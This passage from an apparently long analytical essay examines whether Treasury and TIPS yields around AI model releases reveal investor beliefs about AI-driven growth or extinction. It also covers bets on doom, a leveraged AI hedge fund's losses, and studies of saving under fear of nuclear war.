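Andrews and Farboodi think they can rule out uncertainty as the main cause. Uncertainty about the growth rate compounds over time, so a change in it should affect interest rates for distant years more than for nearer ones. The fall in rates was about the same size for every year they examined between the eleventh and the twentieth. They then calculated how far the other two beliefs would have to move, with *γ* (the aversion to uneven consumption) at 2:

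| If the whole fall came from | Average change per release | All 30 releases added up |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected growth | −0.049 percentage points a year | −1.47 points |
| A smaller yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance | −0.098 percentage points | −2.93 points |

Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible, especially that people can insure themselves against every risk. The totals look even stranger given what investors must have believed at the start. For the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.93 percentage points, it had to be at least 2.93% to begin with. In the model this chance applies only after the first ten years, and over the following twenty it adds up to about 45%. So in late 2022, investors would have given at least a 45% chance that the world would either end or stop needing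 money between about 2032 and 2052, and they would then have lowered that estimate during three years of rapid progress in AI.

The growth interpretation is hardly more plausible. If investors expected 2% growth before ChatGPT, a fall of 1.47 points would leave them expecting about 0.5%. Both totals may be too high, because overlapping windows can count the same fall more than once, and other news may have pushed beliefs back up between releases. Still, anyone who uses these yields as evidence that investors fear AI less now has to explain why a series of impressive models would reassure them.

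Andrews and Farboodi also use the ratio of Treasury prices to TIPS prices to test directly whether changing odds of extinction could explain all of the movement in yields. Suppose a ten-year Treasury that pays $100 costs $60, and a ten-year TIPS that pays $100 in today's purchasing power costs $80. Investors see a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, which would make both bonds worthless. If they lower that chance to 5%, both prices rise by 5.6%, to $63.33 and $84.44, and the Treasury still costs three-quarters as much as the TIPS. A change in the odds of extinction, or of limitless abundance, therefore cannot move the ratio by itself.

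Around model releases, Treasuries with maturities of nine years or more became more expensive relative to TIPS, and the result was statistically stronger for longer bonds. Investors were probably lowering their forecasts of long-run inflation. This change in relative prices shows that something other than the odds of extinction changed, but those odds may also have changed and could explain part of the fall in TIPS yields.

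Andrews and Farboodi mention two less dramatic explanations, Maresca's model of anxious workers and Caballero's model of rich savers. In either model, yields could fall while investors became more optimistic about growth.

### Does AI make government debt safer?

A third group of economists, Kung, Lustig and Paron, thinks the falls in yields may reflect good news for the US Treasury. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), they argue that government bondholders are betting on productivity, whether they realise it or not, because the bonds are backed by future tax revenue, which depends on growth.

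The analysis starts from the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb. If productivity grows by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue, but its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, raising revenue by much more than spending. Taxes rise slightly faster than incomes because people move into higher tax brackets, while pensions already in payment rise with prices rather than wages. Half a percentage point of extra growth would leave federal debt at about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

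They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, currently about $32 trillion, and lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. (A note at the end of the article puts the fall at 101 basis points, so the conversion is rough.) They find that the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points per release, measured over fifteen days around each of 17 releases. If the 70-basis-point estimate is right, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 percentage points per release, or 0.2 in total, to explain that fall. A rise that small is much easier to believe than an AI boom that almost stops growth.

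If US debt had become safer, though, insuring it against default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the price of five-year credit default swaps on the US government around releases, although five-year yields fell. They also reasoned that if Treasuries had become safer and companies hadn't, corporate spreads should have widened around "faster" releases, but the spreads narrowed slightly. This is weaker evidence than the swap prices, because AI news might also have made companies safer.

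The swaps don't refute the theory, because a government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation reduce its debts without defaulting. Kung, Lustig and Paron attribute most of the predicted fall in yields to lower expected inflation and a smaller premium on long-term bonds. But lower expected inflation can't explain why TIPS yields fell. The theory can explain that fall only if investors accepted a smaller premium on real interest rates.

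The theory also depends on what Congress does with the extra tax revenue. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. And if AI replaced many workers, income would shift from wages to profits, and tax revenue might not keep up with growth as it has in the past.

### Open models and rising yields

The companies in Andrews and Farboodi's sample keep the inner workings of their flagship models secret. Other developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) added these open models to the analysis. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025. The open ones come mainly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

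Yields moved in opposite directions around the two kinds of release. These are the estimated changes in thirty-year yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it:

| Thirty-year bonds | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries | Down 13 to 18 basis points | Up 11 to 15 | 27 to 30 |
| TIPS | Down 7 to 10 basis points | Up 7 to 9 | 15 to 18 |

Across open and closed models together, the average change in yields was too small to distinguish from zero. This seriously weakens the case that the falls were a reaction to AI progress in general, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Open models tend to be less capable, and many are Chinese, but Björkegren found that neither difference explained the result.

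Investors may react to a release according to who they expect to benefit. If a closed model's profits go to a few companies, workers elsewhere have more reason to save, which would lower yields. An open model lets many firms build their own AI systems, and they might borrow to do it, which would raise yields. Investors could also think that open models bring more growth or a greater risk of extinction. Some people in AI consider open models more dangerous because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. Borrowing, expected growth and fear of extinction could each raise yields, so a rise alone isn't enough to tell which was the cause.

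Some of the rise in yields around open releases could also simply result from the fall around closed ones. The 47 windows of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, about twice as many as the period contains, so very few ordinary days are left for comparison. Yields rose over the period as a whole, so if they fell around closed releases, they must have risen faster than average on other days, many of which were close to an open release. In several of Björkegren's checks, the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend, while the fall and the difference between open and closed releases held up better.

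Björkegren also found no consistent difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later. That difference is central to Andrews and Farboodi's latest results, but the two samples differ, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around releases that moved forecasts earlier, but the result was less significant.

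### How the result has changed

Andrews and Farboodi have revised the study substantially since they first posted it in July 2025:

| Version | Releases | Main measure | Fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15 in 2023 and 2024, from five companies | Average change | 0.132 points |
| September 2025 | The same 15 | Median change | 0.208 points |
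| July 2026 | 30 from November 2022 to December 2025, from four companies | Sum of daily effects | 0.098 points |

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) raised the figure in September because they had accidentally calculated the first one from a longer sample. In the original version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, they suggested that recent models might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth, but they now say that their data can't settle which explanation is right.

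The direction of the result has stayed the same in every revision, which counts in its favour. But compiling a list of "major" releases involves many choices, and some of them changed between versions. The 2025 versions date OpenAI's o1 from its full release in December 2024, while the latest version dates it from the preview that September. The date for Grok 1.5 moved from March to May 2024. The main sample no longer includes DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. All these choices are defensible, but a p-value doesn't account for the other lists the researchers could have used.

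In the 2025 versions, Andrews and Farboodi also ended their sample at the end of 2024, partly to avoid the tariffs and other policy changes that followed, but more than half of the dates now come from 2025. They do find that yields fell around "faster" releases in each of 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, but each period has only three to nine such releases, so the estimates are imprecise.

The researchers tested other explanations for the fall in yields. GPT-4 and the first Claude, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but the fall remains statistically significant without that date or any other single date. Without certain pairs or trios of dates, yields still fall, but not significantly. For long-term bonds, the fall around "faster" releases remains significant after allowing for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It is also larger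 than they would expect if the releases had merely coincided with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic reports or Treasury auctions.

The timing is harder to explain. Yields start falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release, but Björkegren notes that a prediction market on the date of GPT-5 began to move only four days ahead. Rumours about what a model can do may spread before news of its release date, but they would explain the fall in yields only if bond traders heard them, believed them and thought they mattered for the next thirty years.

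Andrews and Farboodi had expected yields to move more than usual around releases, rising or falling depending on whether a model impressed investors. In the September 2025 version, they instead report moves of ordinary size that tended to go in the same direction. This result is also awkward, because investors who kept getting the same surprise should have learned to expect it. A trader who noticed the pattern could have bought long-term bonds three weeks before each expected launch, and if enough traders had done so, the pattern would have disappeared. Forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so investors may have too. But the same pattern would appear if yields happened to be falling for other reasons when several models came out.

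### Lower around releases, higher overall

The studies compare the weeks around releases with other weeks, so yields can fall around every release and still rise over the years. If a yield fell by 10 basis points around each of ten releases and rose by 15 after each fall, it would end up half a percentage point higher.

AI itself may have contributed to the rises, since companies borrow for data centres whether or not they have just released a model. Technology companies raised $250 billion in debt markets between January and early June 2026, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Analysts partly blamed AI investment for the sell-off in May, when thirty-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007. AI could therefore lower yields when a new model changes investors' beliefs, but raise them at other times through this borrowing.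 PIMCO cites Andrews and Farboodi's study to support its view that AI may lower interest rates, and thinks a healthier federal budget could contribute.

But if the falls are both real and permanent, they are hard to reconcile with the overall rise in yields. Thirty falls of ten basis points would have lowered yields by three percentage points, yet the thirty-year real yield rose by about 0.9 points between the end of 2022 and February 2026. Other factors would have had to raise it by 3.9 points, and deficits, inflation and the Federal Reserve probably didn't do that much. It seems more likely that a typical release lowers yields by less than ten basis points, that the effect fades after a few months, or that other AI news, including the release of open models, pushes yields back up.

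## Would investors who expect catastrophe trade on it?

We can infer beliefs about extinction from bond yields only if people who expect extinction change what they do with their money. They can't bet on it directly, because nobody would be left to collect. A contract that paid $1 million the day after humanity went extinct would be worth nothing to its buyer, whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%. In the basic pricing formula, *m* is zero, so the price is zero for any value of *p*.

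The buyer could profit only by reselling the contract to someone who hoped to resell it to a more worried buyer. A bet that real interest rates will rise has a milder version of this problem. It pays if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. If AI killed everyone without much warning, bond prices would never adjust, and the investor would gain nothing from having been right.

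### Borrowing against the end of the world

Someone who expects extinction can still borrow now and spend the money. Suppose they believe there is a 20% chance each year that everyone dies, and they borrow $100,000 at a real interest rate of 5%, with nothing to pay until the end:

| Length of loan | Amount owed | Chance of surviving to repay it | Expected repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $105,000 | 80% | $84,000 |
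| 10 years | $162,900 | 11% | $17,500 |
| 30 years | $432,200 | 0.1% | $535 |

Hardly any bank would offer the thirty-year loan, which looks almost free to the borrower. Lenders want regular payments, and they usually want a house as collateral for a loan this large and this long, so the realistic version is a bigger mortgage.

Take a homeowner who spends $50,000 a year, borrows $100,000 against the house and spends it over five years. Repayments come to about $6,500 a year for thirty years, so the homeowner can spend $63,500 a year at first and $43,500 after that. With *γ* at 1, we can work out what steady change in yearly spending would be just as good or bad:

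| Believed yearly chance of extinction | Value of the loan to the homeowner |
|---|---|
| 0% | Like losing $3,700 a year |
| 5% | Like losing $1,500 a year |
| 8% | About zero |
| 20% | Like gaining $6,100 a year |

The table leaves out ordinary impatience and any interest on unspent money. Someone who believed in a 20% yearly risk should take the loan, but would gain less than the first table suggests because each extra dollar of spending adds less enjoyment. If they are wrong, they face the loss in the top row for thirty years.

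The economist Bryan Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. That is a fair challenge to someone who expects the end within a few years. But in this example, borrowing is a mistake for anyone who puts the risk below about 8% a year, and a risk of 8% a year means a better than even chance of extinction within nine years. Amodei's 25% within a few decades is about 1% a year, well below that threshold.

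*You can't really bet on doom*, a forum post by someone worried about AI, gives other reasons for not borrowing. A person who borrows because they expect disaster by 2030 could lose everything if it comes in 2032. They could also damage their reputation, since people who have cashed in their pensions to pay for a last trip will have trouble persuading a policymaker that they are serious.

### Paying the pessimist first

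Caplan found a way to bet on extinction by paying the pessimist in advance. His *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms he agreed in 2017 with Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 immediately. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. If Yudkowsky dies first, the debt passes to his main heir, provided the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

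The bet looks like even odds on extinction by 2030, but it is also a thirteen-year loan at a real rate of about 5.5%. What Yudkowsky would have to believe depends on what he would pay to borrow elsewhere:

| Real interest rate on his next-best loan | Chance of extinction at which he breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

A person with high-interest credit-card debt could take Caplan's money without fearing AI. Caplan regards the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. The stakes are also tiny, and Yudkowsky had another motive, which the terms state, presumably as a joke. He hoped to use Caplan's record of winning bets to help save the world.

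In 2026 Greg Colbourn, who campaigns against AI development, accepted $250 from Caplan and agreed to repay an inflation-adjusted $500 at the start of 2030. Because repayment was due in less than four years, the real interest rate is at least 19%. If Colbourn could otherwise borrow at 5%, he would break even only if the chance of extinction by then were about 40%.

Colbourn had already made a larger bet, which his opponent describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. His opponent guessed that the yearly risk of extinction was one in ten million. Two people who disagree by a factor of about a million could accept almost any odds, so the terms reveal very little about either belief. Colbourn has offered to take such bets up to $250,000, and to sell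 a rental house to pay if necessary, but has said that guaranteeing repayment is difficult.

Betting on growth is easier than betting on catastrophe, because the winner can collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, bet $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. The break-even probability is 20%, or about 22% if people who are 15% richer value a dollar 13% less. The bet roughly indicates what the two sides believe about explosive growth, but not how dangerous they think AI is.

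### How much money would it take?

Private bets don't affect bond yields. To do that, believers would have to change how much they save or borrow, and they would need to own a noticeable share of the world's wealth. Suppose some people see a 20% yearly chance of extinction and everyone else sees none. With *γ* at 1 and impatience at 1%, the believers should spend about 21% of their wealth each year, counting future earnings, while everyone else spends 1%. If they could all do so, interest rates would rise by these amounts:

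| Share of wealth the believers own | Ten-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 basis points | 1 basis point |
| 0.1% | 18 | 7 |
| 1% | 164 | 64 |

Believers with 1% of all wealth would have a surprisingly large effect on prices, because they would spend so fast. Real believers would have a smaller effect, since few banks would lend them money against decades of future salary. Their influence would also fade steadily. If the world survived for five years, their wealth would shrink by almost two-thirds relative to everyone else's.

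Investors can have more effect on prices by selling borrowed bonds, but they may run out of money if yields fall before they rise. If the real yield on a single-payment thirty-year bond fell from 3% to 2%, its price would rise by about a third. A trader who had bet against bonds worth three times their own capital would lose everything, even if yields later rose to 10%. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for such obstacles, which can keep a price wrong because the people who know it is wrong can't afford to correct it.

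Distant contracts can also be hard to trade. One reader of Chow and colleagues' 2023 post spent nearly two months trying to sell interest-rate futures for December 2032, kept lowering the asking price, and eventually settled for contracts ending in 2029.

Betting against long-term bonds has been profitable since then. According to the post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written that he was betting against thirty-year government bonds. At the yields reported earlier, a single-payment inflation-linked bond with thirty years to run at the end of 2022 would have lost about 30% of its value after inflation by December 2026. Much of the gain from betting against it would probably have been due to deficits and the Federal Reserve, so a profit on this trade is weak evidence that the trader was right about AI.

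### A fund that bet on fast progress

The best-known investor with short AI timelines is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who launched a hedge fund called Situational Awareness in 2024. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund grew to $45 billion, mainly through shares in memory-chip and data-centre companies. That sum is roughly 0.01% of the world's household wealth. The fund also borrowed three to four dollars to invest for every dollar of its own. With three dollars borrowed for every dollar of its own, a 25% fall in the shares would wipe out the fund's own money.

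In July 2026 investors worried that spending on AI was not producing clear returns, and some of these shares fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell more. In a letter described by Sen and Saini (2026), Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run. The fund finally sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, an investment firm, for more than 10% below the market price.

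Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) gives the results after fees. Together with the July figures, they imply the following for someone who invested $100 at the start of 2026:

| End of | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| June | $540 |
| July | $180 |
| September | $189 |

That investor had nearly doubled their money by September, while someone who joined at the end of June had lost 65%. Neither figure includes October's fall in AI shares. AI kept improving in the third quarter, so the loss came from prices and borrowing, not from a wrong forecast about the technology.

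Aschenbrenner has not changed his forecast much. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter of more than 160 pages, dated 24 November, which also predicts that most of today's companies will lose their value on the way to superintelligence. The fund has stopped borrowing and suspended bets against shares. He wrote, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," but he meant risk to the fund. He likes Anthropic and robots, and expects Nvidia, gold and property to lose value. None of those positions would pay him anything after extinction.

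### Do people who fear AI save less?

There seems to be no survey of how much AI researchers save, only anecdotes. Marketplace interviewed Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, for *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He was not paying into a 401(k), an American workplace pension that is expensive to draw on early, because he thought the long-run chance of catastrophe was substantial and wanted access to his money. Wanting access is a reason to keep savings elsewhere rather than to save less.

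Others with short timelines draw the opposite conclusion. In the forum discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, one person argues that savings become more valuable if AI will soon automate your job, and a computer science student plans to buy shares in AI companies as protection. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who met a computer scientist who put the chance of extinction within ten years or so at 99%. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement, and the man avoided the question. His estimate is equivalent to a risk of about 37% a year, which is a strong reason to borrow.

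He may have been living normally, as most people do even when they are dying. According to the same post, people with a fatal diagnosis change their spending only moderately, apart from medical bills. This fits badly with the Huntington's disease study that Chow and colleagues cite, but skipping college is probably easier than changing lifelong habits.

The evidence about ordinary workers is better, though it concerns jobs. In 2026 researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that workers who worried about losing their job to AI expected to save less over the next year. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* also uses a regression to account for other differences between workers. According to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), among worried workers, men were more likely than women to expect to save less, and those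 over 45 were more likely than younger workers. The effect was much weaker among older workers who had experience with AI at work.

These workers may expect to save less because they expect to have less money, not because they want to spend more before a catastrophe. The finding still counts against Maresca's argument, in which workers who fear automation hold interest rates down by saving more.

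### Fear of nuclear war

During the Cold War, millions of people thought a global catastrophe was likely. At the end of 1983, according to Gallup polls cited by Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989 only 29% did. The economist Joel Slemrod studied in three ways whether such fears reduced saving:

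| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The United States in different post-war years | Saving was lower when the threat seemed greater |
| 1990 | 19 rich countries, 1981–84 | Saving was lower where more people thought a world war likely |
| With Bruce Russett | Americans telephoned in April and October 1990 | People who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving |

*Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for saving. One was the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to catastrophe. Many other things changed from year to year, so this is the weakest of the three designs.

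Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 countries and found that if the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 points lower, holding other influences constant. That difference is too large to be a believable effect of fear. If only the extra tenth of the population changed their behaviour, and they had average incomes, each would have to cut saving by 41% of income. The same relationship would imply that the fall in American fear between 1983 and 1989 raised saving by about nine points, but Americans saved less at the end of the decade than at the start. With so few countries, some other national difference could easily explain much of the pattern.

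The telephone surveys are more convincing because they compare individuals. Russett and Slemrod found that the link between fear and saving held after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. People who feared war planned to save less compared with what they were already saving. Anxious people might still differ from others in ways the survey missed, and none of the three studies measures an effect on interest rates. But together the studies make it harder to argue that nobody changes their saving in response to a possible catastrophe.

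Share prices during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 are much harder to interpret. *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) points out that the S&P 500 was flat over the 13 days of the crisis, and suggests that historians may have exaggerated the danger of war. Econlib (2017) warns against taking comfort from small market reactions to a risk of apocalypse, because even a small risk is terrible and the world can survive only so many such risks. If each crisis carried a 1% chance of ending the world, the chance that one of 69 crises would do so is about 50%.

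Investors did react to the Cuban missile crisis. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) compares the American, Canadian and Mexican markets during the crisis. It finds a statistically significant break in American share prices on 23 October, the day after President Kennedy announced the missiles on television, but the fall was smaller than some one-day falls earlier that year. The effect of uncertainty is clear only in the worst 1% of daily returns, where it was about the same size in all three countries.

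The collection problem predicts a muted reaction. An investor who sold shares would have held cash, which an all-out nuclear war would also have made worthless. Selling made sense only if the investor wanted to spend the money immediately or expected to survive. Chow and colleagues cite a study that found larger falls in the share prices of companies with headquarters in cities the Soviet Union was more likely to target. Investors seem to have been pricing in a war that would destroy some companies but not others.

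### Have bond traders thought about extinction?

Many professional investors have considered how AI might affect interest rates. PIMCO, ING and JPMorgan have offered explanations of the effect. Chow and colleagues thank Aschenbrenner in their 2023 post, among others, for discussing the argument or reading drafts. A few well-funded traders who look ahead can move a price even if everyone else ignores the subject. But the banks and fund managers explain yields through growth, borrowing, inflation and job losses, and don't mention extinction.

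Some readers of the 2023 post objected that prices reflect only what traders have thought about. They doubted that trading firms had estimated the chance of transformative AI, and drew a comparison with early 2020, when shares began to fall only some time after attentive people could see that the new coronavirus would become a pandemic. Scientists had warned of pandemics for decades and investors could learn from past ones, but investors have no historical examples of human extinction.

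The usual reply is that someone would get rich by correcting such a mistake. That argument works fairly well for growth, because a person who sees a boom coming can buy shares and wait, as long as they don't borrow too much. It works badly for extinction, because a trader who spent years working out the true probability could profit from it in the market only if other people came to agree in time, though they could still use it to plan their own spending. The bond market could therefore ignore the risk of extinction almost completely and still be efficient, in the sense that nobody can reliably profit from its mistakes.
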